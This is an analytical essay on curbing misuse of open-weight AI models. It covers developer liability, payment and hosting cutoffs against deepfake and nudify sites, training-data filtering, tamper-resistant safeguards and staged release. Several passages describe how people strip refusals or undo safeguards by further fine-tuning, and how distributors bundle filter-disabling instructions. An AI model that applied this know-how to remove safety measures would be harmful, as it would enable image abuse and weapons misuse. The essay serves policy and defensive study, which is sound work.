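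Opponents of holding developers liable point out that the offender deliberately commits the crime after the model is released. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, but they make an exception when the first party's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's door open cannot escape blame by pointing to the burglar. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), however, the Supreme Court ruled that failing to remove a terrorist group's supporters from services open to everyone was not enough to make social media companies liable for aiding the group's attack. Developers could use similar reasoning, although that case concerned a statute on aiding terrorism, not negligence.

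Causation is another obstacle. If four-fifths of the offenders stopped by the precaution would use another model instead, the precaution prevents only $100,000 of harm and is no longer worth its $200,000 cost. Kapoor and colleagues make this marginal-risk argument about open models generally. But every developer can then point to the others, so none takes the precaution, even if all of them together could prevent the harm. A rule that applied to every developer would deal with this better than separate lawsuits.

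A victim must also show which model the offender used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother took sue several manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills. Each manufacturer's liability depended on its share of the market. That approach would be hard to apply to open-weight models because, unlike the pills, models differ from one another, and nobody knows each model's share of misuse.

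A watermark trained into the weights could help victims sue the developer, because they would need to identify the model but not its user. Developers might therefore be less willing to add durable watermarks, unless the law required marking or gave developers some protection in return.

The harm to open research depends on how broad the liability is. A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from each download, but every download would add to its potential liability. A university might stop publishing weights. Judgments would fall mainly on companies with money and a presence in the country, while anonymous groups that remove safeguards would carry on. Many leading open-weight models come from China, where an American victim may be unable to enforce a judgment.

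The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A victim therefore has to prove that the software was defective but not that the developer was careless. A developer cannot reduce its liability to the victim by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the damage. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect volunteers and much academic work. A company that releases weights as part of its business may not qualify for the exemption. Courts will have to decide whether a model is defective because it lacks safeguards that a user could have removed anyway.

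A narrower negligence rule would hold developers responsible only for omitting specific, affordable precautions that remain effective after release. It would not require a filter that any user can switch off, but it could require checking the training data for known abuse images. Researchers could then predict what the law required of them before publishing a model. The rule would affect only future releases.

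## Does cutting off hosting, payment and search reduce misuse?

A lawsuit against a developer or host can take years, but a payment firm can drop a customer within days, without proving in court that anyone broke the law. Search engines, web hosts and the registries that control internet addresses have similar power, and a trade with thousands of anonymous users may depend on only a few of these services. Someone who wants a nudify app usually finds it through a search or an advert. The app's operator needs computers to run the model, a web address and a way to take money. Even a person who runs a model at home has to get a copy from somewhere.

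Cutting off one of these businesses could therefore affect many offenders whom the police will never identify. Whether it reduces misuse depends on how easily those offenders can find a replacement.

### What spammers found hard to replace

Some of the best evidence comes from junk email. Around 2010, spammers advertised medicines, pirated software and fake watches through hijacked computers, which made the senders hard to trace. In 2011 a team of computer scientists, many of them at the University of California, San Diego, followed the links in these messages and bought the goods. The team could identify the bank that received the money for 76 purchases. These payments went to only 13 banks, three of which handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the advertised goods.

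A few companies also supplied most of the web addresses that spammers used, and one Russian firm had registered almost 40 percent of them. But a spammer could buy a new address for less than a dollar and choose among thousands of hosting companies. By contrast, a new account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and the provider often held back part of the seller's income as security.

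Brand owners soon tested this weak point. They bought goods to find out which bank took the payments, then complained to the card networks, whose rules forbid banks to support counterfeit sales. Some of the same computer scientists tracked the results for a 2012 study, attempting 676 orders from 40 sales operations over about two years. A seller's account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from these sellers, and from sellers whose accounts fell out of use without a complaint.

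| Next order from the same seller | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly drove medicine sellers to another bank. They seem to have put some software sellers out of business, although the table includes only 16 such accounts. The researchers credit the persistence of one large software company, which pursued every seller and each new account that a seller opened.

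The campaign against medicines was less thorough, and sellers adapted. Some disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics in the payment records. Others asked new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, which also put off genuine customers. One marketer complained that only about a tenth of orders were now going through.

Spammers needed a payment for every sale, but most people download open-weight models for free. The brand owners also knew that the goods were counterfeit, whereas a payment firm cannot tell from a transaction whether the woman in an image consented. Cutting off payment is therefore more likely to work against businesses that supply or run models, because they have bills to pay, than against people who use the models at home.

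### Models built to imitate one person

Almost all of the roughly 35,000 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were on one American website, Civitai. Most were LoRAs, small files that adapt an image generator to a new subject or style. A user with a powerful home computer can train one from 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes. Uploaders labelled the models "Celebrity", but one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

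A small group supplied many of these models. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded them to Civitai, about half uploaded only one, while a single user uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders could slow the supply.

At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by illustrating such a model with innocent pictures. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but seems to have acted mainly in response to user reports. The researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there.

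Models made for abuse in general are harder to count. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that more than 29,000 models on the two sites matched search terms associated with abusive imagery. But one of the terms was "realistic", so many of these models may be harmless.

Text models without safeguards are also easy to find. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified more than 8,000 collections of such models on Hugging Face. The host has less reason to remove these than a model made to depict a particular woman, because novelists and security researchers use them too. Developers also often give hosts few rules to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face came with an acceptable-use policy.

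### How payment firms changed Civitai's rules

Civitai had already lost an important supplier, OctoML, in December 2023. OctoML generated images for the site's users, and 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that OctoML's own executives thought some of the images could count as child pornography. OctoML then ended the relationship, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai stayed open, and a year later users were uploading almost 2,400 new AI models of celebrities a month.

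Payment firms had more influence. In April 2025, Civitai responded to their pressure by banning content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also made models of real people harder to find and stopped their creators from earning money through the site, but it did not yet ban these models.

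Despite these concessions, Civitai users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or image-generation credits from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also banned models of real people that month, citing payment firms and new laws. A rival host, Tensor.Art, later restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes creators running out of easy places to post their work.

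Payment firms thus achieved in weeks what years of bad publicity had not. But Civitai did not have to close, because it found a way to accept cryptocurrency and could still attract customers who had no interest in imitating real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) estimates that models for imitating real people made up only 15 percent of the 221,304 items it surveyed on the site. A business that sells only abusive content does not have other customers to rely on.

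### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models, and users organised on Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about one-seventh the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. People may have kept many of the others privately or posted them elsewhere, but some were probably harder to find than before.

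Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured movement between sites more broadly. They collected 23,947 image models that developers advertised for uses prohibited or restricted by at least one major host. The total counts copies on different sites separately. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, but others merely copied cartoon characters. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models included a standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

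The largest monthly increase in these models came in April 2025. About 62 percent of that month's additions were on an archive site that publishes no content rules, and four-fifths of these arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. New uploads to Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. But Civitai's ban on depicting real people came late in May, so these figures provide little evidence of its effect.

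By May 2026 the archive offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, or 12 percent of the harmful models that Wang and colleagues found there. The researchers could count only models that were still online, so they could not measure what share of removed models survived. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, has the same limitation. Almost 99 percent of the sexual models shared on 4chan came through a single archive, and 63 percent of the models on that archive had been deleted by their original host at least once.

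The archive is a weak point too, because so many people rely on it. It stores few files and mostly links to other sites. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the linked files to just 424 Hugging Face accounts. Most of the collections had no description, so a moderator could easily miss them. The researchers recommend that hosts share hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, so that one host can recognise a file another has banned. An uploader can defeat an exact hash by altering the file slightly, but would have to do this for each file and tell other users where to find the new version.

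### The business behind nudify apps

Nudify apps depend on other companies far more than a person with a downloaded model does. Cassidy Gibson and colleagues studied 20 popular nudify sites for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). Most of the sites explicitly advertised undressing women, and their payment methods included credit cards and cryptocurrency.

In the same year, Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 85 nudify sites. Together they attracted about 18.5 million visitors a month, and Indicator estimated that they might earn up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them, and 54 had let people log in with a Google account. A few large companies could therefore make most of these sites harder to use, at least until the operators found replacements.

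Customers of commercial nudify apps seem to differ from people who run models themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared 4chan with six Reddit communities over 165 days in 2025. The Reddit communities had links to 54 of these apps and many promotional posts, while people on 4chan shared model files and helped one another use them. 4chan users mentioned their board's most popular nudification model 1,049 times, compared with 18 mentions on Reddit. Cutting off an app's card payments would affect the Reddit audience much more than the 4chan audience.

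Some commercial services fall between the two groups. Wang and colleagues found that 3,930 of the harmful models they studied were available through two companies that run models for customers over the internet. People who cannot install a model can use it through these companies, but the companies can see and refuse their requests.

Developers also sell their models, which gives payment firms some influence over supply. When developers linked to outside sites, they most often linked to platforms that charge for access, such as Patreon. One operation, connected to 668 models on three sites, published a price list for new models and a record of 914 completed orders. Most of its models were for pornography or cartoon characters, so a payment firm would have to look closely to separate abusive orders from lawful ones.

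### When a whole site closes

The net effect of closing a site is the amount of offending it removes minus the amount it displaces:

net effect = offending removed − offending displaced

If a site with 1,000 abusive posts a week closes and 700 of those posts appear elsewhere instead, the net reduction is 300 posts a week. Closing the site can also increase abuse if its users move to one with better tools or more helpful members.

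The best-studied case is MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity on three other sites rose after it closed in 2025. Displacement had also helped to create MrDeepfakes, which opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

Users moving from MrDeepfakes are unlikely to explain the whole increase in posts in 2025. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts in seven years, an average of 134 a week. One of the other sites gained 737 posts a week, more than five times that average. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average near the end, and sites can define a post differently, but much of the increase probably came from growing demand or better tools. The closure may have prevented some abuse even though the researchers found no overall decline, because the total might have been higher if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

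Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare this to 2018, when two large American sites for sex adverts closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, adverts and visitors had increased on sites outside the reach of American law.

Police can also seize a site's address instead of waiting for a supplier to withdraw. In October 2026 the FBI seized two websites that sold sexual images of children, some of them AI-generated, and French police arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running them. *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026) reports that agents served a warrant on VeriSign, the American company that controls the registry for the sites' addresses. They were able to seize the addresses even though the suspect was in France and the sites encouraged payment in cryptocurrency.

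According to the sites, they linked to files on other services rather than storing them. If so, seizing the addresses shut the sites but may have left the files online. Police had known about the sites since 2024, so the operators could keep selling for about two years. The arrest may matter more than the seizure, because the person who ran the sites could otherwise have registered new addresses. There seems to be no before-and-after study yet of these seizures, or of the closure of the pornography site Motherless in May 2026.

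### New users and people who already have a copy

The number of people who stop offending can be a misleading measure of how much abuse has stopped. Suppose 1,000 people use a model to make abusive images. 600 are newcomers who depend on a website and make two images a month each, and the other 400 have their own copies and make 20 each. When the website removes the model, two-thirds of the newcomers give up and the rest find it elsewhere. If everyone who continues makes as many images as before, the number of offenders falls by 40%, but the number of images falls by only about 9%.

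| Group | People before | People after | Images a month before | Images a month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 600 | 200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| People with copies | 400 | 400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 9,200 | 8,400 |

The removal takes away the newcomers' source for 1,200 images, but they make 400 of those another way, so the total falls by 800. The number of offenders falls by 40 percent, but the number of images falls by only 9 percent.

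The benefit could grow with time, because some people with copies will lose interest and fewer newcomers will replace them. But experienced users can undo this by showing newcomers where to go. In 56 percent of the cases in which a 4chan user began making images, Medeiros and colleagues found a link to people who shared guides, files or advice. Removing those guides might therefore limit displacement more than removing another copy of a model.

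The effect of these measures also depends on who the victim is. Someone who wants fake images of a film star may give up when the ready-made model disappears. Someone who wants images of a classmate will not find a ready-made model of her, so they need either a nudify app or the skill to train a model on her photographs. Banning celebrity models does not affect that person, but closing the app might.

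Search engines are mainly useful to newcomers, since experienced users already know where to look. Before MrDeepfakes closed, researchers described it as the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities. Google said in 2024 that changes to its rankings had reduced exposure to explicit images in searches for such fakes by more than 70 percent. No published study appears to have measured whether fewer searchers then made or requested images. If search engines affect misuse mostly by bringing in newcomers, the benefit of ranking changes would appear slowly and be easy to miss in a count of posts.

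### Should payment firms decide what is allowed?

Critics object that payment pressure lets a few private companies decide which lawful material people can sell. Visa and Mastercard handle so much of the card market that a business they reject may have no alternative. Unlike a court, a payment firm usually does not have to hear both sides or give reasons.

Civitai's history partly supports this objection. Pressure from payment firms led the site to ban fictional fetish content, much of it lawful, a month before it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a subscription site, also banned erotic content about human-like animal characters and blamed payment firms.

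Payment firms have also been inconsistent. Stripe cut off WishTender, a lawful wish-list site that was popular with sex workers but did not allow nudity, 404 Media reports. Stripe did not cut off Civitai or another site that people used to make sexual images without consent, although 404 Media had found that it processed payments for both despite its published rules against serving adult businesses.

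Supporters reply that no company should have to profit from abuse, and that victims cannot wait for a court while images spread. They can cite Pornhub, where Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments in December 2020 after the *New York Times* reported that the site carried videos of rape and child abuse. Within days Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. But performers who made lawful, consensual videos also lost a source of income.

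A better reply is to narrow the rule. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites have documented the age and consent of everyone shown. This addresses the abuse directly, and it doesn't rule out drawings of imaginary characters, because they need no one's consent. A payment firm could similarly require a model host to remove models that imitate a real person unless that person has agreed, without asking it to remove pornography in general. New laws against intimate-image abuse make this requirement easier to justify, because the firm would be following a public rule rather than its own taste.

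Even a narrow rule will produce errors. A moderator may mistake an invented face for a real one, or remove a model that a cartoonist made to mock a politician. Payment firms could reduce the damage by telling a host which models they object to, allowing time for an appeal, and closing the whole account only if the host refuses to act. An appeal would give uploaders more time to make copies, so the host should hide a disputed model while it decides.

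## What can developers do before release?

Upstream controls are measures that a developer applies before a model reaches users, such as filtering its training data or limiting its release. The developer still holds the only copy at that point, whereas hosts and payment firms can act only once the model is available, when people may already have copied it.

Upstream controls rely on deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it harder or less rewarding rather than by threatening punishment. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction around 1960 in his writing about war. A country can discourage an invasion by threatening to retaliate, or by building defences strong enough that it would probably fail. A locked door also works by denial, and it keeps burglars out even if nobody ever identifies them.

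Under Becker's rule, an upstream control lowers the gain from a crime or raises the effort it takes. In the earlier example, the offender gained $300 from the crime and faced an expected punishment of about $202. A control that adds $100 worth of effort cuts the gain to $200, so the crime is no longer worthwhile, even though the offender is no more likely to be caught. The offender also feels the extra effort immediately, whereas a prison term is distant and easy to discount.

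However, the effort has to be hard to avoid. Tse and colleagues point out that if one skilled person removes a safeguard and shares the altered model, everyone else can download it. An offender can also switch to a model that never had the safeguard.

### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Developers usually train it afterwards to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who removes the refusals can still get at the knowledge. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data to try to prevent the model from learning it.

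The most detailed public test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, using two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of documents had too few of these terms to need further review.
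2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated the probability that each contained the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed those above a set threshold.

A leaflet advising people to cover their mouths when they cough might mention pathogens and reach the second stage, but the classifier should let it through. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

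O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data. The strictest filter removed every document the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. This excluded 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase that used more specialised material. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5 percent of documents there.

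The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that did not present the possible answers as a multiple-choice list. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably drop.

The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards used for comparison.

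Even so, 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the models. Casper and colleagues note that further training on this scale may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The research documents and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. Someone with that expertise would also need the model's help less. But nobody has measured how much effort it takes to assemble text that would restore a dangerous ability.

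Filtered models could still use information that a user supplied. In a test of 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up some of what it never learned. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic, helped. But none of the safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied information.

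The researchers also tried mixing false information about biological threats into the training data, hoping to make the models' answers unreliable. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess some answers.

These were small models by current standards, and the researchers had not trained them to act as assistants. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from what remained.

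### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also limited the biology in the training data for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, but with much less effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused a filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

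One likely reason is that a model can still learn a fact after its dataset is halved, since a fact that appeared in 100 documents would still appear in about 50. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that looked relevant and accepted that they would lose many harmless ones too. The two studies also measured different things, since o4-mini and gpt-oss differed in more than their biology data. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare methods.

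### Knowledge, attitudes and shared skills

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that a model can get only from particular documents. In biology, many important facts are the results of specific experiments, such as the conditions under which a procedure works, and a model cannot easily deduce them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI developer Thinking Machines, makes this argument but adds that a model with good general reasoning might still recover some of what a filter removes.

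Attitudes differ from factual knowledge because a model does not need any precise fact to write an insult or comply with a harmful request. Other researchers found that filtering toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need examples of harmful behaviour to learn to refuse it.

Some harmful abilities are also useful. A programmer has to find a security flaw to repair it, just as an attacker has to find it to exploit it. According to Z.AI's documentation for its model GLM-5.3, the model's cyber abilities developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but scores more than twice as high on tests of exploiting flaws. Filtering the pretraining text again would not have prevented this increase, because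 it came after pretraining. Fraud is an even harder case, because writing a convincing message from a bank takes the same skill as imitating one.

### Removing sexual images or images of children

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a vast collection of web images that included pornography, ordinary photographs of children and, as researchers later discovered, hundreds of real images of child abuse. Developers can find many known abuse images by comparing their training data with hash lists maintained by child-protection organisations.

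Removing abuse imagery from the training data does not solve the problem by itself, because an image generator can combine things it learned separately. If it was trained on both pornography and ordinary pictures of children, it may be able to produce abuse imagery without having been trained on any. In 2024 the American child-protection organisation Thorn and its partner All Tech Is Human therefore advised developers to keep sexual content and images of children apart in training. A developer can leave out sexual images, which limits artists who depict nudity, or leave out images of children, which makes the model less useful for schoolbooks and family advertising.

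Stability AI filtered sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained, partly because the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company loosened it for version 2.1 two weeks later. Many people kept using the older, unfiltered version.

Filtering training data probably gives an image generator less lasting protection than it gives a text model against biological misuse. Someone can teach an image generator a new subject from a few photographs, and sexual images of adults are much easier to find than specialised scientific documents. Filtering can still stop people who would use the model unmodified, and it makes the others find or build a modified version.

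Few developers of image models say whether they select training data for safety. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for six image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. Only two, for FLUX and Wan, mentioned the practice, in no more than three sentences each. Checking the result is also difficult, because testing whether a model can make abuse images may be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers.

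### Making safeguards hard to remove

Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive later changes to the model. To measure this tamper resistance, researchers train a safeguard into a model, retrain the model to undo it, and record how much of the unwanted ability returns. They also check whether the safeguard has made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Inventors of these methods often report that a model withstood training on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of method, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2025 that people could undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

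Many of these methods try to make a model forget something, which researchers call unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has often hidden the knowledge but left it recoverable, which would explain why a little further training can bring it back. A safeguard may also resist one kind of change to the model but not another. Casper and colleagues found no test that covered the full range of changes, so a developer could choose a test that its model passes.

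With enough data and training, someone can undo any safeguard of this kind, so developers can realistically aim only to make removal expensive. A safeguard that costs $50 to remove might discourage a curious teenager but not a criminal group, and it discourages nobody once an altered copy is available for free.

With newer approaches, developers try to keep the dangerous ability out of the public release. One approach is to train selected abilities into separate modules that can be left out, though Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. Other proposals would encrypt the weights or tie them to approved hardware. These do not yet work for large models, and a model that runs only with the developer's permission is not really open-weight.

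### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines describes several possible stages, and the developer can learn something different from each.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted organisations use the model through the developer's service | Which weaknesses the model can find, and what defenders need to fix | Yes |
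| Vetted customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers | What it can do after people adapt it | Yes |
| Vetted researchers examine its weights under controlled conditions | How easily the safeguards fail, and how capable the model is without them | Yes, unless a copy leaks |
| The public uses it through a monitored service | What kinds of misuse people attempt | Yes |
| Anyone can download the weights | Only what others choose to report | No |

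The early stages of a staged release depend on vetting, which has the same weaknesses as other identity checks. Until it releases the weights in the last stage, the developer can close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The monitored stages may also give a misleading picture of misuse. Offenders who avoid services that keep records would wait until they could download the model, so the developer would mostly see people who are careless or do not realise they are breaking the law.

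Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, delaying the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills, though OpenAI competes with Z.AI.

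Two weeks is enough time to find some serious problems and warn a few software companies, but not enough for hospitals, councils and small businesses around the world to install the fixes.

### Marginal risk and the decision to withhold weights

Withholding the weights is the only upstream control that an offender cannot undo by altering the model, although someone could still steal or leak them. It also denies the model to every lawful user who needs to run it privately. To decide whether that is justified, developers usually estimate the release's marginal risk:

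marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If people would commit 1,000 harmful acts a year with existing tools and 1,050 after a model's release, the marginal risk of releasing it is 50 acts a year. A dangerous model can therefore add little risk if similar models are already available.

OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an offender with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, then removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model scored slightly higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for meaningfully helping a novice create a known biological threat. On outside tests, the altered model scored 3 to 5 points higher than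 DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compared a version of gpt-oss-120b that the company had deliberately given harmful training with ordinary versions of other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well, and OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk. OpenAI had not given the other models the same training, so the real difference may have been even smaller.

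Thinking Machines carried out a similar test before it released its Inkling models in 2026, and four outside organisations also examined them. The company also considered whether Inkling would be easier to misuse than equally capable models, for example because it handles images and audio. This matters for deterrence by denial because a model with no new capabilities can still add risk by making misuse easier.

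Comparing a new model with existing ones can hide a gradual rise in harm, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model increases harm by 5 percent, each increase may seem acceptable, but after ten releases harm is 63 percent higher (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's approach a moving target and point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests.

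### A lower threshold for open models

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework meant to help developers decide more consistently whether to release a model. Tse and colleagues start from a risk threshold, the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and argue that an open-weight model should be treated as reaching it at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

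Suppose a model would lead to 100 serious crimes a year without safeguards, and society will accept no more than 20. If monitoring and account bans prevent 90 of the crimes, the developer can offer the model through its own service. The developer loses those controls when it releases the weights, so an open model would have to be weak enough to lead to no more than 20 crimes a year without them.

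The framework combines four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a skilled offender has altered it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Because the last factor can change, a model that is too dangerous one year could be acceptable in another. For example, a model's advice would be less useful to someone planning a biological attack if all companies that make DNA to order screened their orders for dangerous sequences.

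Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones. A developer can release the weights of a green-zone model, whose risk would remain broadly acceptable even if someone removed its safeguards. The developer stages or restricts the release of a yellow-zone model and suspends the release of a red-zone model. If no one discovers that a model belongs in the red zone until its weights are public, other companies and governments have to limit the harm.

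The framework also recommends reviewing the combined effect of successive releases, which addresses the problem of a moving baseline. But it gives no formula for weighing the four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It is voluntary, and one of the organisations that wrote it sells AI models.

Current practice falls well short of the framework. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded text models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting data for safety, but only the gpt-oss report described testing a deliberately altered model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, although some developers may have used them without saying so.

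The same paper lists 16 open technical problems, covering training data, tamper resistance, testing, staged release and ways to trace models. Several are basic questions, such as whether a model can develop a dangerous ability from harmless data. According to the paper, private companies currently have little incentive to solve these problems. Developer liability could increase that incentive.

### If someone else will release a similar model

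The most common objection to withholding a model is that a rival company, perhaps in another country, will soon release one like it. Withholding the model would then deprive law-abiding users of a useful tool and delay offenders by only a few months.

That wait is now shorter than earlier estimates of six to twelve months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI measured an average gap in general ability of about four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

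The gap is somewhat wider for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open model tested was four months behind on separate technical tasks and almost seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different measure and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

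A delay of a few months can still prevent harm. Suppose an open release would lead to 200 additional break-ins a month, and a rival will release an equally capable model in five months. By waiting until then, the first developer prevents 1,000 break-ins. If software companies use those months to repair half the flaws the models can exploit, there will also be only 100 additional break-ins a month after release, instead of 200. In this example, a two-week delay would prevent fewer than 100 break-ins and leave little time for repairs.

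AISI makes a similar argument about preparation time, but that time helps only if defenders have access to a capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its closed model Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before similar abilities spread. Defenders without such access may also have to wait for an open model, and this is one of the better arguments against long delays to open releases.

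Delaying a release is less useful against intimate-image abuse than against attacks on software. Software companies can use the time to repair flaws, but nobody can alter a woman's photographs so that an image generator will not work on them. A delay still prevents the abuse that would have happened in the meantime, and it gives schools, hosts and lawmakers some time to respond.

The objection is also weaker if several developers act together. Relatively few organisations can train a model close to the frontier, so an agreement among them could affect most of the supply of such models. Z.AI's participation in the framework suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts some limits in principle. An agreement would have much less effect on image generators, because thousands of people can modify the models that already exist.

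### Older models and lawful users

Another objection is that offenders can keep using existing, unfiltered versions of Stable Diffusion, however carefully developers filter their next release. For still images, these older models are already good enough to cause serious harm.

New releases can still add abilities that older models lack. AI-generated abuse videos multiplied in 2025, when several open video models came out. The developers of those models could have made such videos harder to produce, even though older image generators remained available. AISI also suggests that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. This would work mainly on people who want the best general-purpose model, since an offender whose old model does what they want has no reason to switch.

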